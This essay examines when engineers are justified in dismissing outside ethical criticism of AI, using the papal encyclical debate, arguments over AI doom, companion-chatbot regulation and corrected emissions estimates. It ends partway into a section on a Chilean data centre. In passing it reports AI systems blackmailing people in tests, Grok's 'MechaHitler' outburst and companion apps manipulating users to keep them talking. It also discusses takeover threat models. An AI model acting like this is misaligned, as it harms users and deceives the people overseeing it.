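# When engineers are right to dismiss outside ethical criticism of AI

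## What the dismissal says and whom it is aimed at

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most widely used AI systems. Much of the ethical criticism of these systems comes from academics, journalists, campaigners and clergy who do not work at those companies. They object to biased outputs, job losses, the growing power of a few firms, or the chance that a future system will escape human control. The people who build the systems often reply that the critic does not understand the technology. Sometimes that is true and is reason enough to dismiss the criticism. It can also be true but irrelevant to the criticism, or false.

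An outside critic criticises AI work without belonging to the team, company or field that does it, and may or may not have technical training. Dismissing the critic means setting the criticism aside as technically uninformed or irrelevant, without acting on it or answering its substance. An engineer who explains why a claim is false has answered the critic, even if the explanation is rude. People around the industry also speak of being inside or outside the tent. Colleagues expect insiders, who share the work and its information, to raise complaints in private. Outsiders can complain as publicly as they like, but insiders don't have to listen to them.

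Many of these disputes concern alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as its developers, users or society intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, defined it as making sure AI systems are "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, asked only that the AI be trying to do what a given human wants. Both definitions appear in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay by the computer scientist Dai. They differ over whose intentions count, which is also the subject of much ethical criticism.

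Two research communities study what can go wrong with AI. AI safety focuses on loss of control and severe risks, up to human extinction, while AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and harms that people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community. The split is probably less clean than that figure suggests, because they sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both. Still, safety researchers and ethicists are often outsiders to each other as well as to the companies.

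### The stance at its strongest

A language model's behaviour depends on its training data, the objective its developers optimise and the tests they use before release. Anyone who wants different behaviour has to change one of these. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. If a critic writes that companies ought to build honest machines, the engineers already agree. Perhaps the people who compared sample answers during training preferred the flattering ones, so the training rewarded flattery. The engineers then need a change that removes the flattery without making the chatbot useless or surly, and criticism that doesn't address the comparisons, the scoring or the tests cannot help them find it. On this view, alignment is engineering, and moral exhortation does not improve a model.

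Experience in the field partly supports the view. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes training as "more an art than a science", and he writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the way models generalise from their training has repeatedly surprised researchers. If people with ten years of practice mispredict these systems, someone reasoning without that experience should expect to do worse. But the same unpredictability counts against an engineer who promises that some harm will not occur.

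Outsiders also see less of how AI models are made. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that industry now develops most of the important components of the leading language models. A critic who gets a detail of training wrong may have had no way to check it. The detail is still wrong, but the developer might have prevented the error by sharing more information.

The argument's last step is weak. Even if a criticism cannot improve the training procedure, it does not follow that nobody should act on it, because companies also decide whether to release a model, whom to sell it to and what to tell its users. People can also correctly report that a machine burned them without knowing how to repair it.

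### Four forms of the dismissal

In practice the stance takes four forms, and each calls for different evidence.

The plainest dismissal is that the critic has the facts wrong. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing writers on AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs built with anything like current methods will end up with motives nobody intended and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They rely on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that love ice cream. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, reply that the analogy fails on a technical point. They note that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and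 nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all the network's parameters directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since you can predict fairly well what someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will think of it. They are right about the difference in mechanism, which anyone can check, but this doesn't settle how much of the book's conclusion depends on the analogy.

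Another charge is that the critic is out of date. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares formed their arguments well before language models existed, did not foresee them, and did not predict that systems with such command of language would be easy to make friendly. Pope Leo XIV met a similar complaint after he published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI, on 25 May 2026. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought that the pope had avoided the humbling fact that machines are overtaking people at prized kinds of thinking. Ball complained that the encyclical sidesteps it by "saying that AI cannot 'really' this and that", according to *"The Grand Humbling"* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter by an admirer of the pope. An argument's age proves little by itself, because an old argument fails when something it relied on has changed,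 and anyone who calls it outdated should say what changed.

Another complaint is that a criticism gives engineers nothing to act on. The computer scientist Philip Agre described AI researchers making this complaint in the 1990s. Roytburg and Miller report it as the "scoping argument" against AI ethics, which holds that a call for justice or inclusivity may lack the detail needed to alter a model's architecture or training. Whether ethical demands could ever become engineering requirements is a separate objection. Amodei asks something comparable of people who want drastic government action. He thinks such action may become necessary, but first wants stronger evidence and "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules". That is a fair condition for writing laws, but it would be a poor reason for a company to ignore a vague warning that it has the means to investigate.

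The last form of dismissal concerns the person making the criticism. Jeremy Nixon, who worked in Google's central AI laboratory and co-founded AGI House, a San Francisco group house for AI researchers, said of the Church, "They couldn’t have a position on it, because they don’t understand it." The New York Times reported the remark in an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*. Nixon's reason was that the encyclical read to him like the policy papers that think tanks circulate, but in the report he doesn't identify any false statement in it about how AI works.

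Technical people also disagreed among themselves that day. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican presentation that researchers find internal states in their models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". The pope had written that such systems feel neither joy nor pain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through the encyclical paragraph by paragraph in *RTMH*, reads Olah as endorsing it while disagreeing with its central claim about AI. Olah still wanted to hear from the pope. Nixon, a former insider, doubted both men and thought Olah's claims were not necessarily scientific.

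The charge of incompetence, that the critic could not possibly have a position, differs from the others because it would excuse people from reading the criticism. Someone has to read it to show that the critic has misdescribed gradient descent, relies on obsolete systems, or proposes nothing. In real disputes, however, the charges overlap. Amodei writes that "people who don’t build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how often a neat theoretical story turns out wrong. He says this while answering the claim that training will inevitably make AIs seek power, and he also gives reasons for rejecting that claim. He says it assumes a machine with one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Readers can test those reasons without considering who builds AI systems.

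### Outside and non-technical are different things

People who work outside the AI companies can often code, although the word "outsider" suggests that they can't. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, holds no post at these companies. Mint's *'Orwell foretold in 1984'* reported that he said he agreed with the pope's core sentiments. The same round-up includes a flat rejection ("Bad take from the Pope") from Blake Scholl, whose company develops supersonic airliners. Scholl, who like the pope works outside the AI laboratories, argues from economic history that technical revolutions destroy some jobs and create others.

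Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose worries about superintelligent machines later became a technical agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five research problems, including negative side effects and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller connect negative side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. When Bostrom proposed it, engineers could not have put any of it into a training run. This history shows that people without a laboratory can pose questions that laboratories later work on, though it does not show that the philosophers' predictions were right. A rule that admitted only builders to the discussion would have shut out some of the founders of alignment research.

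Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, is technically trained but outside the companies. She notes that Bostrom, who in her words has "approximately zero background in machine learning research", told the New York Times that alignment is "a technical problem". She does not conclude that he should keep quiet, but she finds it ironic that a philosopher hands the hard work to engineers, much as computer scientists like to say that ethics lies outside their expertise. If each side defers to the other, neither decides what the system ought to do.

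Dai's own criticism concerns the training method. In preference training, a person or another AI model compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers train a separate model on many such choices to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores to improve the chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic, she writes, aimed for answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. Dai asks why they chose those values and whose interpretation of them they used. With enough comparisons, the separate model may converge on a general account of what is better, but only if a single such account exists. Where people disagree, something like an average of their views is easier to build than a way of handling the disagreement, and it also suits a company with a product to sell. She also suspects that the method produces a chatbot that sounds good more than one that is good. When asked to describe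 a female Asian student whose name began with M, ChatGPT named her "Mei Ling" and Claude named her "Mei Chen", and both described her as shy, studious and chafing under her parents' expectations.

Two replies to one prompt are only anecdotal evidence, and she wrote when GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were the points of comparison, so an engineer could fairly ask for newer and broader tests. But the engineer could not fairly say that she ignores how the systems are trained, and her question about whose values count would remain even if the replies to the prompt improved.

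Some people fall between insider and outsider. *Let's have more partial insiders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes non-employees who have some of what employees have, such as access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its training data. Such a person may know more about a given model than many of the company's staff. Conversely, an ethicist employed by the company may have no technical training.

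### Safety critics hear it too

Engineers direct the dismissal at longtime writers on AI as well as at ethicists and humanists. Yudkowsky has written about AI for longer than most current engineers have worked on it, yet Barnett and the other Mechanize founders call his and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. Besides making the point about evolution, they respond to six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of "alien drives", including a chatbot that blackmailed people in tests and the episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The founders argue that all six look human, and note in Grok's case that Hitler was a human being. They add that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody, and that developers made models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and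 patching them.

The replies also addressed substance. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, went through the text passage by passage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which is hard to describe as a human drive. Grok's outburst, on S.K.'s account, followed from an xAI employee's standing instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and not from an attempt to trick it. No model of the time could have taken over or survived without people, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. A reader who answered Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum made the more general point that asking for evidence from present systems does not refute an argument about abilities those systems lack.

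The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable conflicts with the claim that the six cases show the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares say they show, because evidence cannot count against an unfalsifiable theory. Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders might answer that Yudkowsky and Soares would reinterpret any result, but that is a criticism of the two writers rather than of their theory. The point about gradient descent is sound but limited. Fine control over every parameter lets developers fit a model's behaviour closely to their examples, yet several different motives could produce the same behaviour on those examples and different behaviour later. On patching, the two sides disagree about whether AIs will pass through a stage at which they can do visible damage and people can still correct them. The Mechanize founders expect such a stage, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a threshold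 after which people could not recover from a first failure. Someone who understands how models are trained could hold either view.

Amodei's essay drew similar protests. He takes AI risk seriously but warns against "doomerism", meaning thinking about that risk in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi calls the label an ad hominem attack and quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses the industry of dismissing critics as too "theoretical" while defining evidence so narrowly that the only option left is to keep building. Zvi also quotes MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, which says that Amodei got their argument wrong. Yudkowsky explains that the argument never required a machine with a single goal. He says a machine that wanted a hundred things would behave just as dangerously, and that he used one goal in his examples because it makes the mechanics easier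 to follow. If he is right, Amodei, an insider, corrected outsiders for an assumption they had not made.

### Criticising from inside and from outside

A critic might therefore reasonably try to get into the tent. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher (2023) describe the benefits and drawbacks of doing so in *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*. An ethicist employed or funded by a large technology company has access to the people who can change things and can persuade them without a public fight. But the company may use the ethicist to show that it takes ethics seriously while changing little, a practice they call ethics-washing. The ethicist also tends to adopt the company's view of what is possible, and to drift towards minor problems and the technical details of existing products. And if every ethicist made the same choice, the companies would only become more powerful and respectable.

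Staying outside avoids the complicity and lets critics make proposals that no employer would welcome, but it also reduces their influence. They may lack an audience, and people with power may see them as cranks or nuisances. Full independence is hard to achieve anyway, since technology companies also fund universities and independent institutes. Sætra and colleagues conclude that combining both strategies is desirable, and that government regulation is a necessary counterweight to the companies.

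Timnit Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google, which seemingly forced her out after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. She then founded an independent research institute. Leaving Google did not reduce her understanding of language models. Sætra and colleagues suggest that other ethicists imagine making a similar challenge to their own employers or funders, and ask whether the response would be resistance, inaction or punishment. The exercise can also help readers of criticism guess which objections insiders are likely to keep to themselves. A company that heard only from insiders could expect more advice on how to adjust its models than on whether to build them.

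Olah said something close to this at the Vatican. He argued that every leading laboratory works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that well-meaning researchers do not escape them. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reports that he concluded outside scrutiny is essential. Aleteia's *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation* (2026) quotes his closing hope for a long collaboration with "those who can see what we, from the inside, cannot". Anthropic (2026) presented the speech as part of its own initiative to widen the conversation about AI, so the company had something to gain from being seen to listen. That is a reason to watch what it does with the criticism it invites, but it does not weaken Olah's argument about incentives.

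## Separate the claims the criticism makes

A single sentence of criticism can contain several claims, and a critic who is wrong about one may be right about another, so anyone judging the criticism has to separate them first. For example, a campaigner might write in a newspaper column, "This companion chatbot is built to keep lonely users talking, it stores what they say in its weights, its maker profits from their dependence, so it should not be sold to minors."

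Companies design companion chatbots, such as the popular Replika and Character.AI, to act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. An engineer who reads the column will probably object to the word "weights", and rightly, because a conversation does not normally change them. But the campaigner also makes claims about the company, its users and what it should be allowed to sell, and knowing about weights doesn't help much in judging those.

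### Five kinds of claim

Ethical criticism of AI makes claims about how a system works, what it can do, what effects it has, how its makers behave, and what ought to be done. The first four kinds are factual, and the last is normative, meaning that it concerns what someone should do or what is good.

The statement about weights is a claim about how the system works. The code, the training records or the developer's documentation can settle it, and technical knowledge helps more with this kind of claim than with any other. Someone who has trained language models will often spot an error immediately, while a lay reader would have to look it up and might misread the answer.

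The campaigner assumes, without saying so, that the chatbot can hold a lonely person's interest night after night. Tests settle claims about ability, and technical knowledge helps in designing them and in checking that the version tested is the one on sale. But a user with no training can show that a chatbot can do something by getting it to do it.

Dependence is an effect on people, and you can know exactly how a language model works without knowing whether lonely people come to depend on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested another such effect, whether talking to a chatbot helps or harms people's relationships with other people. It randomly assigned participants to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. The random assignment matters because lonely people may seek out chatbots, so a survey that finds chatbot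 users lonelier than everyone else can't show which came first. Psychologists, statisticians and some engineers learn to deal with this problem, but building chatbots doesn't teach it.

Whether the maker profits from dependence is a question about conduct. Financial accounts, internal messages and testimony would settle it. Engineers at the company may have seen some of these, but engineers elsewhere know no more about them than the campaigner does. Courts regularly deal with such claims. According to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Deciding those cases will require more evidence than inspecting a neural network can provide.

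"Built to keep lonely users talking" contains two claims. The first, about how the product works, is that it has features that prolong conversations. The second, about conduct, is that the company put them there for that purpose. A reader who misses the distinction may accept evidence for the first as proof of the second.

The remaining claim, "it should not be sold to minors", is normative. Evidence can count for or against it, but only together with some view of what companies owe to minors. Engineers' training gives their views on that question no special authority.

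### What happens to a conversation

During a chat, a language model reads the conversation so far and produces the next stretch of text without changing its weights. In March 2023, people worried that a chatbot might learn one user's secrets and repeat them to another. David C and Paul J wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models*, for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that what someone types does not automatically go into the model. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most developers of AI agents still leave weights fixed after release because updating them continually is costly and complicated.

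Users may well object that the chatbot remembers them. It can do so with fixed weights if the software around the model saves notes and supplies the relevant ones later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such a system, made by their own company, on simulated conversations with bank customers. After each conversation the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote itself a rule for next time. With these notes, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its rate without them, and to 2.6 times when the agent also saw the right solution after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each did better after reading notes the other had accumulated, which shows that the useful information was in the notes. The system also shares its notes across users. The old worry about secrets can therefore be sound even when the explanation is wrong, because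 a companion chatbot with a carelessly designed store of this sort could pass one user's confidences to another without any change to its weights.

Providers may also train later models on stored conversations. David C and Paul J warned that the provider can see what people type and will almost certainly use it for development at some point. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves by further training on their conversations unless they opt out. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default.

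They also concluded that four of the six appear to train on children's chats, but for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI they inferred this because the companies accept users from the age of 13 and do not say that they treat teenagers' chats differently. Google, the fourth, said it would use teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. OpenAI now lets parents control training for linked teen accounts. The study left out makers of companion apps such as Character.AI, so anyone checking the campaigner's claim would need to read the policy of the company in question.

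Some developers, such as the programming-tool company Cursor, update weights much more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into scores, adjusts all the weights accordingly, tests the result and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor says most other providers release a new model only every few months. Even at Cursor, the update comes after the interactions that inform it, and it pushes the model towards behaviour that users accept rather than storing what they said. But an engineer who tells the campaigner that conversations never affect a model's weights is also making a factual error, arguably a more reassuring one than the campaigner's.

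The campaigner should have written that the maker may keep what users say and train later versions on it.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

An ethical argument needs at least one normative premise as well as its factual ones. Critics often leave it out because it seems obvious, and they leave out factual premises too. Written in full, the campaigner's argument might run:

1. The chatbot has features, put there by its maker, that keep lonely users talking.
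2. It stores what they say in its weights.
3. Its maker profits from their dependence on it.
4. Minors who used it would be at least as likely to become dependent.
5. Companies should not profit from making minors dependent on a product.

Therefore the company should not sell the chatbot to minors.

The campaigner never stated the fourth and fifth premises. Minors appear only in the conclusion of the original sentence, and an engineer could reasonably have complained about that.

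A premise is load-bearing if the conclusion no longer follows without it, or is clearly weaker. The test is to cross it out and reread the argument. The conclusion follows just as well without the second premise. Without the third, the argument no longer establishes the dependence condemned in the fifth. Without the first, the company can say that people depend on its chatbot the way they depend on a telephone, which weakens the conclusion but leaves some of the case intact.

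The answer depends on the conclusion as well as the premise. If the campaigner had demanded that the company destroy its model, it would matter a great deal whether users' words had gone into training. In October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that restricts how chatbots may treat minors. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that offenders may have to delete unlawfully collected data and models trained on it. In a case about that remedy, the engineer's point about weights could decide the outcome. But the corrected claim might still support the remedy, since King and colleagues note that a developer may keep benefiting from deleted chats through models already trained on them.

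The test can mislead when a critic gives two separate reasons for the same conclusion. Crossing out either one leaves the other, so neither looks necessary, but crossing out both leaves the conclusion unsupported. Someone who has refuted several premises should therefore remove them all together before deciding what is left. It is also easy to help the critic unfairly by quietly replacing a bad premise with a better one. Correcting "weights" to "logs" changes little here because the conclusion barely depended on that premise, but if a correction rescues the whole conclusion, the reader is judging a different argument and should say so.

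### Facts and what ought to be done

The need for a normative premise goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality move from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining the change. Millgram (1997) points out in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that what Hume meant by this is controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)* gives the position usually drawn from it, that nobody can simply deduce a moral obligation from statements of fact. This modest claim is enough for judging criticism of AI. If a trial showed that one teenager in fifty became dependent on a chatbot, someone would still have to decide whether that was too many.

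An engineer's defense of the product can have the same gap. Suppose an engineer answers the campaigner by saying that users enjoy the chatbot and choose to come back. These are factual claims, and to conclude that selling the chatbot to minors is acceptable, the engineer also needs the premise that companies may sell minors whatever they enjoy.

Both sides of the argument over New York's law relied on such premises. In The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*, the industry group Tech:NYC says that keeping children safe should not mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn. Common Sense Media, which advises parents, says the law will outlaw features that are dangerous and even deadly. Some of this disagreement is factual, since one could find out whether the law cuts children off from useful tools. But two people who agreed about all the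 law's consequences could still disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safety.

Technical facts can still defeat a normative claim. "Ought implies can" is the principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If the campaigner demanded that the company remove a child's confidences from the weights of a model that had never trained on them, the demand would fail because there would be nothing to remove. Similarly, a mathematical result about fairness shows that certain demands cannot all be met at once.

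People often say "cannot" when they mean that something would be expensive, take longer than they would like, or make the product worse. Those may be good reasons against a demand, but they have to be weighed against the harm, and the engineer isn't the only person entitled to weigh them. A vague demand is also different from an impossible one. Boston 25 News reported that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined, and asked where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. An engineer can fairly say that nobody can build to a rule whose limits are undefined, but the remedy is to define them.

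An engineer's claim that a demand is impossible to meet can also support the criticism. Assemblymember Bores, a sponsor of the law, argued that companies unable to make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children, according to the automated meeting summary in Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill*. An engineer who replied that nobody can guarantee a safe chatbot would be granting his premise. A company can stop selling a product even when it can't fix it. It may not be able to keep out every minor who lies about their age, but the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, allows for this. The bill would bar minors from companion chatbots but require companies to use "reasonable" age checks, as Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?* explains.

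### Dismissing a claim, an argument or a critic

An engineer who has caught the mistake about weights can dismiss three things that differ greatly in scope. The narrowest is the claim itself, which is false as the campaigner wrote it. Showing this is enough to dismiss the claim, and the campaigner should withdraw it.

To dismiss the argument is to say that the campaigner's reasons don't support the conclusion. A false premise justifies this only if the argument depends on that premise and a corrected version wouldn't support the conclusion either. The argument doesn't depend on the claim about weights, so an error there doesn't justify dismissing it. Refuting the argument would still leave open whether companies should sell such chatbots to minors, because someone else might have a better argument for the same conclusion.

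Dismissing the campaigner means disregarding their other claims, including ones the engineer hasn't checked. The engineer is predicting that those claims will be wrong too, and one mistake is poor evidence for that. Someone who confuses weights with logs may still have read the company's accounts correctly. The evidence would be much better if the campaigner repeatedly made the same sort of mistake, or repeated this one after seeing the correction. The mistake would also do more damage to the campaigner's credibility if they had claimed to be an expert on training language models. Jeremy Nixon dismissed the Church in this way when he remarked that it couldn't have a position on AI.

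Engineers should want these limits to hold, since they make mistakes too. If one wrong statement about training disqualified a person from the discussion, it would disqualify both the campaigner and the engineer who said that conversations never affect the model's weights.

### What is left of the campaigner's argument

With the second premise corrected, the argument depends mainly on claims about features, dependence and minors. There is decent evidence that some companion apps have features that prolong conversations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt or fear of missing out. These messages significantly increased engagement. An engineer defending the invented product would have to show that it does nothing similar.

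The audit doesn't establish why the messages were there. Models can pick up habits that nobody intended. Preference training, for instance, can teach a model to be clingy if people rate clingy answers highly. Composer once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the scoring. So the claim that a product was "built to" do something needs evidence about the company's decisions, although knowingly keeping such a habit is also a decision.

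The campaigner's claim about profit also needed more care. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing, but it does earn more from a user who can't bear to cancel. Judging the claim would require knowing how this company makes its money.

The argument is most open to challenge on dependence. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness and distress, but also that the bond may become addictive, with users putting the chatbot ahead of people they know. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines users' own accounts. Some users were distressed when their companion's behaviour changed. Another was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", though that person's loneliness may well have come before the chatbot. *Living with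 AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people, but that alone doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a randomised trial that points the other way. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. This is evidence against the claim that companion chatbots are addictive by nature, but it is weaker evidence against the campaigner's claim, which was about lonely people. People who use a chatbot because researchers assign it to them may differ from those who seek one out at a bad time in their lives, and an average can hide a few people who fare badly. On this evidence the campaigner can say that some users become dependent and suffer for it,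 but not that lonely users generally do. The campaigner offered nothing on how minors compare with the people in these studies.

Whether harm to some users is enough to keep the product from minors depends on the normative premise. New York's legislators thought such harm justified restricting the features. From 1 January 2027, a chatbot talking to a minor may not claim a personal relationship with them, flatter them or encourage them to keep the conversations secret, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). It also may not use what the minor said about their health or personal life in an earlier session. This last rule applies wherever the company stores the information, so the campaigner's mistake about weights would not affect it.

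The law also suggests a better reply to the campaigner. If particular features cause the harm and the company can remove them for minors, the campaigner's premises support banning those features, and the campaigner needs a further reason for banning the sale. An engineer is well placed to say whether removing the features would work.

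## Check the figures: two errors about energy and water

When a critic relies on a number, a reader can often check it without knowing much about AI. The reader can find the number's source and unit, separate what somebody measured from what they assumed, and then ask whether the critic's conclusion still holds with the corrected figure.

Many people have read that a question to ChatGPT uses 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues traced this claim in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025). In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. A paper published that October multiplied his estimate by 0.3 watt-hours, Google's figure for one search from a 2009 blog post. Nobody involved had measured ChatGPT's electricity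 use, and Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI. Of 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues examined in April 2025, 53 repeated the claim.

That number fails the first check. The two errors below take longer to find, and the people who made them had done a lot of work.

### An architecture search at Google

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from training several language models. Its largest estimate was for a neural architecture search at Google, an automated procedure that trains thousands of candidate networks to find a better design. The estimate was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent, a unit that counts every greenhouse gas by its warming effect. This is about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

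Their calculation is easy to redo. They multiplied 274,120 hours of computing by about 1.5 kilowatts, the power draw of a machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors. They multiplied the result by 1.58, to include the extra electricity an average data centre uses for cooling and other overheads, and by 0.954 pounds, the average emissions from a kilowatt-hour of American electricity. The arithmetic is right, and they stated their assumptions.

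Two years later Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the same search at 3.2 tonnes and said the first estimate was 88 times too high. Dividing 284 by 3.2 gives 88.75, but the less rounded figures in pounds give 88.2, which agrees with their claim.

Most of the gap arises because Strubell and colleagues assumed that the search trained every candidate at full size. To save money, Google's researchers had tested the candidates on a small proxy task and scaled up only the best ones. The proxy used a smaller model, which cut the computation per training step by a factor of 2.3, and an eighth as much text per step, which cut it by a further factor of 8. Together, these differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Correcting for them brings it down to 15.2 tonnes.

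The remaining factor of about 5 comes from the equipment. Google ran the search on TPUs, chips it designs for AI, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy as P100s. Its data centre in Georgia also had an overhead of 1.10, while Strubell and colleagues had assumed 1.58. Georgia's electricity was about as carbon-heavy as the national average, so clean power did not contribute to the difference.

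The 2019 paper contained a clue to the mistake. Strubell and colleagues listed the search twice, once as 274,120 hours on eight P100s and once as 32,623 hours on a single TPU. That is 67 P100 hours for every TPU hour, whereas Patterson and colleagues found that a TPU did this work only 3.6 times as fast. But the 2019 paper gave no emissions figure for the TPU, because the chip's power draw was not public. Patterson and colleagues later measured it at 208 watts. Using that number in the 2019 formula, with the same average data centre and average grid, gives about 4.6 tonnes for the search, so the critics could have come reasonably close to Google's answer if the power draw had been published.

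In a Twitter thread, Strubell wrote that Google's figures were "technically more correct", mainly because Google had used proprietary information such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. This is only partly right, because carbon intensity hardly mattered and the larger factor came from the proxy task, which Google's researchers had described in their published paper on the search. All three of those researchers also worked on the rebuttal, though, where they agree that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered across several subsections. The paper also left out the chip's power draw.

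Seven of the rebuttal's nine authors had posts at Google, which had an obvious interest in a lower number. But anyone can redo the correction for the proxy task from published details, and that correction alone shows that the original estimate was nearly 19 times too high. The rest of the rebuttal's correction relies on Google's measurements of its own chips and building, which outsiders have to take on trust.

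The correction badly damages the case against this particular search. Google used the resulting design to train a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. But the 2019 paper's recommendations don't depend on the 284-tonne figure. They were that researchers should report training time, that academics should get fair access to computing, and that the field should value efficiency. Strubell and colleagues had also gone through the logs of one of their own projects and found 4,789 training jobs behind one finished model, with emissions they put at about 36 tonnes. Google's correction doesn't affect those findings. Patterson and colleagues endorsed the calls for reporting and efficiency, and *Primer* (2021), the paper on Google's next architecture search, included an emissions estimate of 2.06 tonnes.

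The version that reached the public was worse than the original. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, describe how a tweet with the "five cars" comparison led newspapers and magazines to report it as the emissions from training an AI model. The figure was for a one-off search for a model design. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that training the medium-sized model found by the search emitted 2.4 kilograms, roughly 120,000 times less than the figure people quoted. They compare the mistake to overestimating the emissions from manufacturing a car a hundredfold and then using that number as the emissions from driving one.

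The "five cars" figure is probably too low for training a large language model today. Luccioni and colleagues report that Google gives 1,247.61 tonnes for its Gemma models and Meta gives 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, the latter about 40 times the disputed estimate. These numbers don't vindicate the estimate, which was about a different job in 2018, but they do weaken any reassurance drawn from the rebuttal. The 2022 paper predicted that the total footprint of training would level off and then shrink this decade if the whole field adopted good practices. That prediction was conditional, and figures for single models can't refute a claim about totals, but the largest training runs have grown enormously since.

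### A data centre in Cerrillos

The journalist Karen Hao made a simpler mistake in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book on OpenAI and its industry. Google had proposed a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago, Chile, and residents opposed it during a severe drought. Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population.

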